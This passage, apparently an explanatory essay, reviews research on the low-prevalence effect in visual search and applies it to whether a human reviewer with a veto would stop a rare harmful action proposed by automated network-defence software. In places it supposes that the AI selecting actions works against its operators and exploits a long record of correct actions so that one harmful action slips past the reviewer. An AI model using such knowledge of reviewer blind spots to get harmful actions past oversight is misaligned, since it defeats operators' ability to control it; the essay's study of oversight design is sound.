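# The low-prevalence effect and whether a human veto would catch a rare harmful automated action

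## Rare targets, missed threats and how detection is measured

The low-prevalence effect is a finding from the psychology of visual search that people miss a target far more often when it is rare than when it is common. A target is the thing the observer is looking for, prevalence is the share of all cases that contain it, and a miss is a target that the observer does not report. The effect matters most in jobs such as airport baggage inspection and cancer screening, where almost every image is harmless and missing the exception can cost a life. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, reports that breast screening in North America finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women. By contrast, half of the displays in the standard laboratory search task contain a target.

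Computer security can put a person in the same position as the radiologist. An organisation may let software defend its network without waiting for permission, and keep a person on hand to stop it when it goes wrong. Whether that person would notice one harmful action among thousands of good ones depends heavily on how people behave when targets are rare.

### The veto task

Suppose a defence system watches a company's network and can isolate a computer that seems infected, block traffic to an address that looks hostile, or revoke an account that a thief appears to be using. Each action appears on a reviewer's screen before it runs, and the reviewer has a short time, called the veto window, to stop it. If the reviewer doesn't stop it in that time, the action runs.

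Nearly all of the actions are correct. Occasionally one is harmful, for example because the "infected" computer runs the payroll or the account belongs to the only engineer who could repair the damage. The cause may be an ordinary error or misleading data fed to the system by an intruder. Or the AI system that selects the actions may be working against its operators, and may have chosen this one because it is harmful.

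The reviewer's target is the harmful action. Each case has one of four outcomes, whose names come from detection research.

| | Reviewer stops the action | Reviewer lets it run |
|---|---|---|
| **Action is harmful** | Hit | Miss |
| **Action is correct** | False alarm (a wrong veto) | Correct rejection |

The term "correct rejection" is awkward here because the reviewer rejects the idea that the action is harmful and lets the action go ahead.

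If a system errs once in 1,000 actions, its reviewer is looking for errors at 0.1% prevalence, well below what most experiments have tested. Making the system more reliable lowers the prevalence further, which makes the reviewer's job harder.

If the reviewer doesn't respond, a veto lets the action run, while an approval prompt blocks it. Suppose a reviewer stops 84 of every 100 harmful actions when attentive, but is away or busy during one window in five. With a veto, this reviewer stops about 67 of the 100, because every harmful action that arrives during an absence goes through. An approval prompt blocks those actions too, raising the total to about 87. However, it also makes one correct action in five wait for an answer while an attack may be spreading.

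In most laboratory studies of rare targets, volunteers must press one key for "present" or another for "absent" before the next case appears, so the studies leave out misses caused by not responding. A reviewer with a veto gives the "absent" answer by doing nothing. One who does nothing because they are distracted, tired or away therefore produces the same result as one who has considered the action and judged it fine.

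### Misses at 50%, 10% and 1%

Researchers in radiology had suspected for years that low prevalence might bias diagnosis, but the experiment that made the effect widely known came from outside medicine. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) showed twelve paid volunteers displays that imitated X-rayed luggage, with semi-transparent grey photographs of objects piled over one another on a noisy background. The volunteers had to decide whether each display contained a tool.

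The experimenters varied how often a tool appeared. Each volunteer searched 200 displays at 50% prevalence, 100 of which held a tool, and 200 at 10% prevalence, 20 of which did. At 1%, 200 displays would have held only two tools, so each volunteer searched 2,000 displays to meet 20.

The volunteers missed about 7% of the tools at 50% prevalence, 16% at 10% and 30% at 1%. In a second experiment in the same paper, the miss rate rose from 11% to 25% to 52% as the target became rarer.

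The study used only twelve people and 240 rare tools, so its exact percentages deserve little weight, but the direction of its result has held up much better. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) lists the tasks in which other researchers have since found it: searches for a horizontal line among vertical ones or a letter among other letters, and tasks involving road hazards, moving displays, baggage images, mammograms and skin lesions. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes miss rates that rise from 10% to 30–40% or more when only prevalence changes.

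Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* describes an experiment with guns and knives in X-ray images of bags, with 20 threats in either 40 bags or 1,000. The weapons were equally visible in both sets, and the only difference was the 960 extra harmless bags.

A supervisor who counts mistakes could easily overlook the problem. In Wolfe and colleagues' first experiment, observers missed 7% of tools at 50% prevalence, or 35 per 1,000 displays, and 30% at 1% prevalence, or three per 1,000. The number of misses fell to less than a tenth, while the chance of missing any particular target rose fourfold. A log of vetoes would have the same problem, because a poor reviewer of a good system would produce few vetoes and very few known misses.

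### Items that appear in fewer than one bag in 600

Laboratory studies have trouble testing target prevalence much below 1%. Showing one volunteer 20 targets at 0.15% prevalence takes more than 13,000 searches, and few people will do that many. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, avoided this problem by using data from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players inspect simulated X-rays of carry-on bags for forbidden items.

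*Screeners miss the really rare stuff* (2013), a Duke University release carried by Medical Xpress, describes an analysis of 78 kinds of forbidden item, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. When one of those 30 was present, players found it only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items with a frequency above 1%. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* gives the same two percentages but a total of about 200 million trials, while the Duke release gives 20 million searches. Mitroff and Biggs write only of "millions of trials" in their abstract. Any of these totals is enough to measure detection of items that would hardly ever appear in a laboratory study.

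Detection fell with the logarithm of frequency, so each tenfold drop in how often an item appeared lowered its detection rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. This relationship accounted for about 92% of the variation between items (adjusted R² = .92), a figure unrelated to the 92% detection rate for common items.

The game data show that people can miss most instances of a rare kind of target even when targets overall are common. The 2005 figures could not show this because they covered only a single kind of target. Half of the bags in the game contained something forbidden, so players were finding things constantly. They were not bored and had not fallen into a habit of answering "nothing there", but they still missed the items that hardly ever came up.

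In screening mammography, cancer is present in roughly one case in 200, but architectural distortion, one specific sign of it, appears in fewer than one case in 2,000, according to Mitroff and Biggs. A reviewer of automated defences would probably also see each kind of harmful action much less often than harmful actions overall. If one action in 200 were harmful, and there were ten equally common kinds of harm, each kind would come up once in 2,000 actions. The reviewer might get very good at catching a familiar error, such as the system repeatedly mistaking a print server for an infected machine, but let through a kind of harm that has come up once before or never.

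The study did not test professional screeners, as Smithsonian magazine pointed out. The rare and common items in the game were also different objects, whereas a laboratory experiment can show the same item at two frequencies. Some of the rare items may have been harder to see, which could explain part of the gap between 27% and 92%.

### Sensitivity and criterion

A miss rate alone cannot show how good somebody is at detection, because a reviewer who stops every action misses nothing. Accuracy can also mislead, since at 1% prevalence a reviewer who never stops an action is right 99% of the time. Signal detection theory separately measures how well the observer's evidence distinguishes targets from harmless cases and how much evidence the observer requires before reporting a target.

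In a simple model, the observer gives each case a single number, x, for how suspicious it looks. Targets usually get higher numbers than harmless cases, but some harmless cases get higher numbers than some targets. On a graph, the numbers form two overlapping bell curves, one for harmless cases, centred at 0, and one for targets, centred somewhere to the right.

Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The curves coincide at a d′ of 0, where the observer is guessing, and barely overlap at a d′ of 4.

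The criterion is a cut-off on the same axis, and the observer reports a target whenever x lies above it. The miss rate is the area under the target curve to the left of the cut-off, and the false-alarm rate is the area under the harmless curve to its right. Moving the cut-off to the right makes the observer more conservative, so false alarms fall and misses rise. The curves do not move, so the observer's ability to tell targets from harmless items stays the same.

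Researchers cannot observe the curves directly. They work back to them from the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F. A function called z turns each proportion into a position on a standard bell curve (z of 50% is 0, z of 84% is about 1, z of 16% is about −1), and then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where c is the distance of the cut-off from the point midway between the two centres. An observer with 84% hits and 16% false alarms has a d′ of 2 and a c of 0. A positive c means a lean towards "nothing there".

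On these measures, the low-prevalence effect is mainly a change in criterion. Caruso and colleagues call this a consistent finding of the literature, and Kunar and colleagues likewise describe a large shift in c with no change in d′. People mostly keep their ability to tell a rare target from a harmless case, but they demand more evidence before reporting it. Searchers also give up sooner when targets are rare, so some of the targets they miss are ones they never looked at.

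### The cut-off that minimises cost

Demanding more evidence for a rare event is reasonable, and the theory shows how much more. Write p for prevalence. At any value of x, the height of the target curve divided by the height of the harmless curve measures how strongly that value favours "target". For two bell curves of equal width this ratio is exp(d′x − d′²/2). The observer should report a target when the expected cost of staying silent exceeds the expected cost of speaking up:

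p × ratio × (cost of a miss) > (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm)

The ratio therefore has to exceed a threshold, β:

β = ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

Taking logarithms and solving for x gives the ideal cut-off:

x* = d′/2 + ln(β)/d′

The first term is the point midway between the curves. The second moves the cut-off to the right when targets are rare or false alarms are harmful, and to the left when misses are harmful. Because the second term is divided by d′, an observer with poor evidence has to move the cut-off further than one with good evidence.

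Suppose an observer has a d′ of 2, and a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. The ideal policy at three levels of prevalence is as follows.

| Prevalence | β | Ideal cut-off | Targets missed | False alarms among harmless cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1.0 | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | 9 | 2.1 | 54% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 99 | 3.3 | 90% | 0.05% |

With the same eyesight and evidence, the same observer should miss 16% of targets when they are common and about 90% when one case in a hundred is a target.

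Ten thousand cases at 1% prevalence contain 100 targets and 9,900 harmless cases. The ideal observer misses about 90 targets and raises about five false alarms, for a total of 95 errors. An observer who keeps the cut-off at 1.0 misses only 16 targets but raises about 1,570 false alarms. With no reviewer, there are 100 errors, all of them misses. If the aim is to make as few errors as possible, the best reviewer with this quality of evidence is only slightly better than no reviewer.

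The 90% depends on the two curves being equally wide, which looks doubtful for baggage images. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019) cites studies that favour a different measure, d_a with a slope of 0.6. That slope makes the target curve about two-thirds wider than the harmless one, as one might expect if some weapons are obvious and others very well hidden. If the cut-off of 1.0 still gives 16% misses and 16% false alarms, the wider target curve lowers the ideal miss rate at 1% prevalence to about 63%, which is still a majority of the targets.

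The width also affects measurement. In the same example, plain d′ would appear to rise from 2.0 to 2.9 as the observer grew more cautious, even though the observer was no better at telling targets from non-targets. If a study reports only d′, readers can therefore mistake increased caution for improved skill.

Real volunteers seem to shift their criterion less than the formula prescribes. Wolfe and colleagues' volunteers missed 7% of the tools at 50% prevalence. Suppose, for the sake of the arithmetic, that they also raised false alarms on 7% of the empty displays. Their d′ would then be about 3, and an ideal observer with that d′ who weighed misses and false alarms equally would miss 23% of the tools at 10% prevalence and 53% at 1%. The volunteers missed 16% and 30%. By this calculation, their misses at low prevalence are not a sign of carelessness, and someone who cared only about the total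 number of errors might have told them to report fewer tools.

Few people care only about the total number of mistakes when the target is a bomb, a tumour or an action that takes down a hospital's network. The formula accounts for this by weighting misses and false alarms by how bad they are. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, that ratio cancels the 99-to-1 ratio of non-targets to targets at 1% prevalence, β returns to 1, and the ideal observer again misses only 16% of targets. A reviewer whose misses are disasters would therefore do very badly with a policy that lets 90% of the harmful actions run, even though that policy is right when all mistakes are equally bad.

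The lower cut-off also produces 1,570 false alarms per 10,000 cases. In the veto task, each false alarm is a correct defensive action that the reviewer has stopped, possibly during a real attack, so wrong vetoes can also do harm.

People respond to the consequences of their decisions, but it is less certain that they weigh them in anything like this way. Kunar and colleagues describe an experiment in which payment for correct answers and a penalty for each missed target reduced the effect. But in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, where reward sometimes favoured one target and prevalence another, prevalence had the stronger influence on what people found. In the experiments in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, people missed fewer of the more dangerous hazards, but rarity still raised the miss rate. A reviewer who has heard that a missed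 harmful action would be catastrophic will probably lower the cut-off somewhat, but it would be optimistic to assume that the reviewer lowers it as far as the consequences require and keeps it there through months of correct actions.

Only better evidence reduces both misses and false alarms. With equal costs at 1% prevalence, d′ would have to rise from 2 to about 4.2 to bring the ideal miss rate back to 16%, and false alarms would then stay below one in 1,000. For a veto, this means the harmful action must look plainly different from the correct ones in what the reviewer can see and check before the window closes.

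## Three answers to whether a human veto would work

Researchers who accept the same experiments can still disagree about whether a reviewer would catch a harmful automated action. Most of them wrote about luggage, X-rays or email, so the numbered versions below state the extra premises needed to apply their arguments to a veto.

### The veto will mostly fail

The pessimistic answer rests on what Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, call the prevalence paradox. As automation lets fewer attacks through, the person checking for the rest becomes more likely to miss them. They developed the idea with a simulated office email task, in which automation would remove attacks before a person saw them. In the veto task, the automation proposes the actions itself, but a similar argument applies.

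1. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer.
2. The reviewer's targets are harmful actions, and a more accurate defence system proposes fewer of them.
3. Each improvement in the system therefore makes the reviewer more likely to miss any particular harmful action that remains.
4. Organisations let software act without permission only when it is right nearly all the time, so harmful actions are rare enough for people to miss most of them.
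5. The veto will therefore let most harmful actions run in the systems that depend on it.

The first step is the low-prevalence effect, and the second is close to a definition of accuracy. The fourth is the most doubtful, because a miss rate can rise without passing half. Its best support is the phone-game study by Mitroff and Biggs, in which players missed most of the items in the rarest group. Sawyer and Hancock do not take the fifth step. They warn that the human check weakens, but they also offer design countermeasures, which would be pointless if the check were bound to fail.

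To illustrate the paradox with invented numbers, suppose a reviewer misses 20% of harmful actions when one action in ten is harmful, and the miss rate rises by 15 percentage points each time the system becomes ten times less likely to take a harmful action. The results for every 10,000 actions would be as follows.

| Share of actions that are harmful | Harmful actions | Miss rate | Harmful actions that run | Actions reviewed for each one stopped |
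|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 20% | 200 | about 13 |
| 1% | 100 | 35% | 35 | about 154 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 50% | 5 | 2,000 |

The number of harmful actions that run falls from 200 to five, so the paradox is no reason to prefer worse automation. But the reviewer contributes less, stopping 80% of the harmful actions in the first row and half in the last, where the reviewer has to look at 2,000 actions for each harmful one stopped.

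The paradox also undermines the common safety calculation that treats the machine and the person as independent barriers and multiplies their failure rates. Suppose an organisation tests its reviewer in an exercise where 10% of the actions are harmful and measures a miss rate of 20%. It then puts the reviewer behind a system that errs once in 1,000 actions. Multiplying the two rates predicts that two harmful actions will run in every 10,000. On the numbers in the table, five will, because the machine's accuracy makes harmful actions rarer and the reviewer therefore misses a larger share of them.

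Better automation may also remove the errors that are easiest to catch. A system that has learned not to isolate the payroll server no longer makes a mistake that almost any reviewer would notice. The remaining errors are more likely to be ones where the evidence is misleading, and it may mislead the reviewer too. This would lower the reviewer's sensitivity as well as make the criterion more conservative, so the veto would weaken even if people responded sensibly to rarity.

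Ordinary errors become less frequent as the system improves, but an AI system acting against its operators might need only one harmful action to succeed. A long record of correct actions would make the reviewer more likely to miss it. Sawyer and Hancock consider a related possibility, in which one side in a cyber conflict defeats the other side's staff, instead of its software, by deliberately making attacks rare.

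### Training and test items could make the veto work

A more hopeful answer is that people do miss rare targets, but the cause is something an employer can change. It draws on Wolfe and Van Wert's model of search, which Kunar and colleagues summarise. In this model, the searcher decides whether each item they inspect is a target, which depends on their criterion. They also decide whether to keep looking, which depends on their quitting threshold, meaning how long they search before answering that nothing is there.

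A reviewer of automated actions also makes both decisions. The quitting threshold determines how many details the reviewer opens before deciding, such as what the computer does, who uses it and which alert led to the action. If the only detail that shows the action is harmful is on the third screen, a reviewer who usually stops at the first will miss it, however low the criterion is.

The hopeful argument can then be put in five steps.

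1. When targets become rare, people demand more evidence and stop looking sooner, but they keep most of their ability to recognise a target.
2. These habits depend on how often people expect a target and how much they care about finding it.
3. An employer can influence both through practice, feedback, test items and incentives.
4. The reviewer's screen contains enough evidence to tell most harmful actions from correct ones.
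5. A reviewer with suitable training and incentives will therefore stop most harmful actions, even when real ones are rare.

Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, attribute the laboratory effect to changes in how observers decide and respond, and write that a burst of frequent targets with feedback can reduce it. Madhavan, Gonzalez and Brown (2013), in *The Impact of Target Base Rate on Training and Transfer of Learning*, describe the proposal as short retraining periods that would let observers keep a good criterion during the long stretches when targets are rare.

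Evans, a researcher who has worked with Wolfe, proposed a version for breast screening in *Is the human brain wired to miss breast cancer*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. Radiologists would read a series of cases with many cancers before the day's screening, and Evans expected this to make them "less conservative in their interpretations". The article also raises the idea of adding known cancers to the normal workload. A security team could copy either method by starting each shift with a set of proposed actions, many of them harmful, or by planting harmful-looking test actions among the real ones.

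The researchers behind these methods disagree about why they should work. Wolfe's group emphasises the criterion. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, argue instead that test items make a particular kind of target seem more common, so people look for things that resemble it. If the benefit comes from a lower criterion, practice on one kind of harmful action might also make a reviewer readier to stop other kinds. If it comes from directed attention, a reviewer whose test items all involve isolated servers may become very good at noticing those but no better at noticing a revoked account. Becker and colleagues see this as a practical limit for baggage screening, where threats take many forms.

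Another way to change behaviour is through incentives, which Kunar and colleagues divide into payment and motivation that comes from the task itself. A missed cancer can kill, whereas nobody is hurt when a volunteer fails to find a letter T among Ls. The researchers ask whether people would search better if they signed a pledge or heard why the work matters. A security team could similarly tell its reviewers what each computer does and who would suffer if it went offline.

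The law also reflects confidence in people's ability to correct a machine. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including by overriding an output or stopping the system. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks that persist after other safeguards. Under the article, overseers should also be able to stay aware of people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The article applies to far more than network defence, and it doesn't specify what share of harmful outputs an overseer must catch. The hopeful argument depends on overseers catching a high share, which awareness alone may not achieve.

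### The laboratory result may not carry over

Other researchers doubt that the laboratory effect is a good guide to work elsewhere. In the laboratory, a volunteer glances at a picture, presses a key and moves on. In many experiments the volunteer also learns at once whether the answer was right. These conditions could produce some of the misses, and a reviewer with a veto works under different conditions.

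1. The rise in misses depends partly on quick answers that people cannot take back, feedback after every case and mistakes that harm nobody.
2. A reviewer reads a description of an action and its context, can reconsider until the veto window closes and faces real consequences for a mistake.
3. The reviewer also seldom finds out straight away whether a decision was right.
4. Under these conditions, rarity raises the miss rate much less, or not at all.
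5. Laboratory miss rates therefore say little about how often the reviewer would miss a harmful action.

The argument about hasty answers comes from *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007). Fleck and Mitroff distinguish errors of perception, where the observer never notices the target, from errors of action, where the observer notices it but has already pressed the key for "absent". Someone who has given the same answer hundreds of times may give it again before thinking. They tested this by letting some observers correct their previous answer, and concluded that low prevalence "may not be a generalizable cause" of high miss rates.

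Fleck and Mitroff also compared the pace of their task with that of real work. Their observers completed 1,400 searches at an average of less than three seconds each, whereas a radiologist typically spends 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray and reads fewer than 100 a day. They thought hasty answers were unlikely to explain why radiologists working at that pace miss disease. Airport screeners spend about three to five seconds on a bag, which is closer to the laboratory pace, but Fleck and Mitroff still considered the link to their task tenuous because the images, responses and motivation differ. By the same comparison, a reviewer with two minutes for each action would resemble the radiologist, and one with five seconds would resemble the screener.

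Madhavan and colleagues point out that in real baggage screening, people respond physically only when they detect a threat, so an observer may be unable to tell an error of action from an error of perception. They therefore built a task in which each bag stayed on the screen for four seconds. Participants clicked on a weapon if they saw one and otherwise let the time run out, much as a reviewer lets a veto window close.

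A reviewer in this position can't press "absent" by mistake, which removes one source of hasty errors. However, pressing the wrong key can alert someone to a mistake, and a reviewer who does nothing gets no such signal. The reviewer can reconsider only while the window is open, and has little reason to if the action looked fine the first time. The chance to reconsider is therefore worth less in a veto than in Fleck and Mitroff's task, where observers could still correct an answer after the next picture had appeared.

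Caruso and colleagues argue that laboratory studies that give feedback after every case may overstate the effect in workplaces where people get little or none. When targets are rare, nearly all of the feedback confirms that "nothing there" was correct, so observers learn that targets hardly ever appear and become less willing to report one. Without feedback, observers who keep answering "nothing there" may start to suspect that they have missed some targets.

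Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, connects this suspicion with an opposite tendency called prevalence-induced concept change, in which people widen a category as its members become rarer. A reviewer who has not seen a dangerous action for weeks might begin to treat mildly inconvenient ones as dangerous. If this happens in the veto task, managers may have to worry more about wrong vetoes than about misses.

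This is compatible with the proposal to use feedback as a remedy, because the effect depends on what people learn from the feedback. Feedback during a burst of frequent targets makes people think targets are common, whereas feedback on a normal stream of work confirms that they are rare. A screen that marked every permitted action as "confirmed correct" could therefore make a reviewer worse at spotting harmful ones, even though each message was true.

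Doubts about whether the laboratory findings apply to a human veto remove one reason to expect the veto to fail, but they are not evidence that it works. A reviewer could still miss harmful actions because the time allowed for a veto is too short, or because of automation complacency, which means checking a machine less because it is usually right.

### Five questions that divide the answers

1. Do people fail to see rare targets, or do they see them and decide against them? If they see the target and hold back, training could lower the criterion. If they notice it just after answering, a chance to reconsider would help, and the doubts about the laboratory gain support. Pessimism is better founded if people never look at the detail that matters and cannot learn to look longer.

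2. Do trained professionals miss rare targets at work? A similar rise in misses among radiologists and airport screeners would count heavily against the claim that the effect belongs to the laboratory. If experience and real consequences removed it, the prevalence paradox would lose its first premise in the settings that matter.

3. Do people approving automated actions miss the harmful one? This is the closest comparison with the veto task. Misses that rise as the automation improves would support the paradox directly, while reliable detection of rare errors would favour those who think context changes the task. If people miss many errors at every level of accuracy, the veto fails for some other reason.

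4. Do feedback, test items or more reviewers reduce the misses? Lasting improvements that extend to unfamiliar harms would favour the hopeful answer. If the benefits fade or cover only harms that resemble the test items, the pessimists are right about the harms that nobody anticipated.

5. What do wrong vetoes cost, and what does a deliberate opponent change? According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, bursts of frequent targets also increased false alarms. The hopeful answer can tolerate this if a wrong veto merely delays an action, but not if each one gives an attacker time to spread. An opponent that chooses when to act and writes the description on the reviewer's screen would favour the pessimists, because the context that was supposed to help the reviewer could be false.

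## Whether people fail to see rare targets or decide against them

A searcher can miss a target by never looking at it, or by looking straight at it and judging it harmless. The searcher reports "nothing there" in both cases, so researchers infer which happened from how long people search, which mistakes they make and where their eyes go.

### The two-threshold account

Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) proposed the model described earlier, with a criterion for each item and a quitting threshold for the whole search, in *Varying target prevalence reveals two, dissociable decision criteria in visual search*. In this model, a search is a series of small decisions instead of one judgement about the whole picture.

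1. The searcher attends to one item and compares the evidence that it is a target with the criterion.
2. If the evidence exceeds the criterion, the searcher answers "present" and the search ends.
3. If it does not, the searcher moves on to another item or, on reaching the quitting threshold, answers "absent".

When targets are rare, people require more evidence before calling an item a target (a stricter criterion) and stop searching sooner (a lower quitting threshold). Both changes increase misses and can reduce false alarms. Stopping sooner can reduce false alarms because a person who inspects fewer harmless items has fewer chances to misjudge one. Error counts alone therefore can't distinguish the two changes. Response times help because a lower quitting threshold makes "absent" answers faster, while a stricter criterion doesn't necessarily do so.

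A simpler explanation is habit. Someone who answers "absent" 99 times in 100 may start pressing that key too quickly and make mistakes as a result. Wolfe and Van Wert tested this by putting a target in 98% of their simulated bags. If habit were the whole cause, their volunteers should have become quick and careless with the "present" key. They did raise more false alarms, but their "present" answers were no faster than usual, and their rare "absent" answers became much slower.

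In another experiment, Wolfe and Van Wert varied prevalence in a smooth wave over 1,000 searches. The volunteers' criterion and the time they took to answer "absent" followed the wave, but their sensitivity and the time they took to answer "present" did not. A single overall criterion could explain the errors but not these response times, which is why the model has two thresholds.

People seem to set the quitting threshold partly from how long their successful searches take. In *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times*, experimenters tracked people's eyes and added a target to the display partway through a search, which let them control how long it took to find. When targets appeared early, people inspected fewer items before giving up on displays without a target. In one experiment, they answered "absent" more than three seconds (25%) sooner than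 in a control experiment without this manipulation.

If reviewers of automated actions learn in the same way, they will learn how long to look from the errors they have already caught. If every error a reviewer has caught was obvious within five seconds, the reviewer has little reason to spend 40 seconds on the next action, even if the only sign of harm is in a log that takes 30 seconds to open and read.

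Some answers may come from expectation rather than from the display. In *Prevalence based decisions undermine visual search* (2013), people doing a difficult search reported targets faster when they expected targets to be common. They responded similarly in an experiment that contained no targets, so their answers must have depended partly on expectation. Where targets are rare, the same habit would favour "absent". A reviewer who is still unsure near the end of the veto window would therefore let the action run because actions are usually fine.

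### Hasty key presses

Fleck and Mitroff attributed misses of rare targets to mistaken key presses. They asked twenty volunteers to look for a tool among 3 to 18 grey, partly blurred objects, such as toys, birds and fruit. Tools appeared in 50%, 10% or 2% of displays. Ten volunteers could reverse their previous answer by pressing Escape during the next search, and the other ten could not. The volunteers missed the following shares of tools.

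| | 50% prevalence | 10% prevalence | 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction allowed | 10% | 19% | 31% |
| Correction allowed, first answers | 8% | 19% | 27% |
| Correction allowed, final answers | 4% | 10% | 10% |

The Escape key let people take back misses they had already noticed, and about 94% of corrections were of misses. It did not make people search more carefully, since the two groups' first answers were about equally bad. The volunteers who couldn't correct themselves also showed signs of noticing their misses. After missing a rare tool, they slowed down by 161 milliseconds on average, although nobody had told them they were wrong.

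These data are too few to show that prevalence stops mattering once people can correct their answers. Each group had only 200 tools to find at 2% prevalence, and the final miss rate still rose from 4% to 10%. With ten people, that rise was not statistically significant, but the experiment could easily have failed to detect a real effect.

Harder searches soon gave a different result. In *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed* (2009), Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe let people correct their answers while searching simulated baggage, and the low-prevalence effect persisted. Observers can correct a miss only after recognising the target. They can easily recognise a hammer among birds and fruit just after answering, but may never notice a weapon under several layers of semi-transparent clutter. In their 2013 paper on airport screeners, Wolfe and colleagues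 add that slips of the finger would matter little at a checkpoint, because a screener can call a bag back.

When Wolfe and another group of colleagues penalised volunteers for answering too fast, miss rates stayed fairly high. Fleck and Mitroff replied that volunteers could have avoided the penalty by starting each search later, and that watching the clock may have distracted them. Hasty answers probably explain a good share of misses in easy, fast searches and a much smaller share in difficult ones.

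A reviewer with a veto has no "absent" key to press too soon, but the effort of answering may still matter. In *Effortful responses change quitting strategies in visual search*, a conference abstract, people pressed three keys for one answer and one key for the other. When "absent" took three key presses, they searched empty displays for longer and missed fewer targets. A veto puts the effort on the opposite answer, because letting an action run takes none, while stopping it takes at least a click and perhaps a written reason. The comparison is imperfect because the volunteers could move to the next case by answering, whereas a reviewer may have to wait for the veto window to close.

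### Targets that people never look at

Eye tracking is the most direct way to tell whether people saw the target. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, describe an earlier eye-tracking study by Peltier and Becker in which targets appeared in 10% of displays. In 76% of the misses, observers had never inspected the target, and in the rest they had inspected it but failed to recognise or report it.

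Peltier and Becker also found that rarity changed how people judged the items they did inspect. They used a model in which evidence about an item builds up until it reaches one of two boundaries, "target" or "harmless". At low prevalence, observers' judgements began closer to the "harmless" boundary. Observers therefore spent less time looking at harmless items and more time looking at targets, because they needed more evidence to call something a target.

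These results come from one task at one low prevalence, so the 76% could be quite different elsewhere. But they suggest that many misses would remain even if people were asked to be less cautious in their judgements, because in those cases the observer never judged the target.

In *Failures of perception in the low-prevalence effect*, Hout and colleagues (2015) ruled out early quitting as the cause by showing objects in a rapid stream that observers could not end early. Observers looked for two kinds of target, one common and one rare, and one or the other appeared in half of the trials, which prevented long runs of "absent" answers. Observers were still more likely to miss the rare kind. In an ordinary search with eye tracking, people sometimes looked directly at a rare target without reporting it.

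A security team could roughly make this distinction from software logs, without an eye tracker. Suppose a reviewer lets a harmful action run, and the evidence against it was on a details page. If the reviewer never opened the page, they stopped looking too early. If they opened it and still let the action run, the evidence was poor, their criterion for vetoing was too strict, or they missed the relevant line.

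### Displays that nobody can quit

Many monitoring jobs are not divided into separate cases and never require an "absent" answer. A sonar operator, for example, watches a changing screen and responds only when they see something. If rarity causes misses mainly by making people end each search early, it should cause far fewer misses in these jobs.

Becker and colleagues tested that prediction with 193 online volunteers, who looked for a letter T or L among 24 similar shapes. Some volunteers saw still displays that changed every six seconds. Others watched shapes drift across the screen for 24 minutes and pressed a key whenever they saw a target. Targets appeared in 10% or 40% of the six-second periods, and nobody received feedback on accuracy.

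Across moving and still displays, people found an average of 48.4% of the targets at 40% prevalence and 43.5% at 10%. The drop was about the same size for both kinds of display. Movement made people more reluctant to respond in general, and they found only 37.3% of rare moving targets.

A second experiment used Hout and colleagues' two-target method. Volunteers looked for both letters, one of which appeared in 40% of periods and the other in 10%. They found the common letter 41.4% of the times it appeared and the rare one 36.8% of the time. Movement again made no clear difference to this gap.

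Becker and colleagues explain the misses with an activation threshold that determines which items people inspect closely. Each item on the screen gets a level of activation, which is higher if the item stands out or resembles the target, and people inspect only the items above the threshold. When targets are rare, the threshold rises, so people inspect fewer items. This also shortens the search on a still display, because the observer runs out of items above the threshold sooner. If the display is moving, the observer keeps watching but lets more items pass without inspecting them.

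The paper's title overstates what the experiments show. Some of the effect remained when there was no trial to quit, but the experiments didn't measure activation. Without eye tracking, Becker and colleagues could not rule out that volunteers sometimes looked away or stopped searching, which would be another form of quitting. The effect was also small, at about five percentage points in each experiment, although prevalence fell only to 10%, and harmful actions would be much rarer than that for a reviewer of reliable automation.

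Other researchers found the effect in similar tasks. In the 1960s, Colquhoun and Baddeley asked people to watch a series of automatically changing displays of circles and respond whenever one circle was slightly larger than the rest. People missed more targets when targets were rarer. Chan and Chan (2022), in *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, used items that gradually changed colour and also found more misses at lower target rates.

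Chan and Chan suggest that continuous search removes one source of error. An observer who must answer "present" or "absent" for every display can guess from how often targets have appeared, but an observer who is waiting for a target has no separate trials to guess about. The veto task resembles both. Actions arrive one at a time, so a reviewer can reason that this one is probably fine because nearly all of them are, but as in continuous search, the work continues if the reviewer says nothing.

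If the activation account is right, a reviewer scanning a list of proposed actions would miss harmful ones with ordinary summaries. The reviewer would open only the entries that look odd, and as harmful actions became rarer, an entry would have to look odder to be opened. A longer veto window would not help, because the reviewer would still not open the harmful entry.

### The 2026 meta-analysis

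Caruso and colleagues combined the published experiments to measure the shift in criterion and find out what changes it. They used 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a prevalence of 1–30% and one of 40–60%. An earlier meta-analysis by Horowitz (2017) used 37 comparisons from 13 publications.

They expressed each result as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual results. A negative g for the criterion means people demanded more evidence when targets were rarer.

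| Measure | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | −1.80 | −2.14 to −1.46 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.13 | −0.11 to 0.37 |

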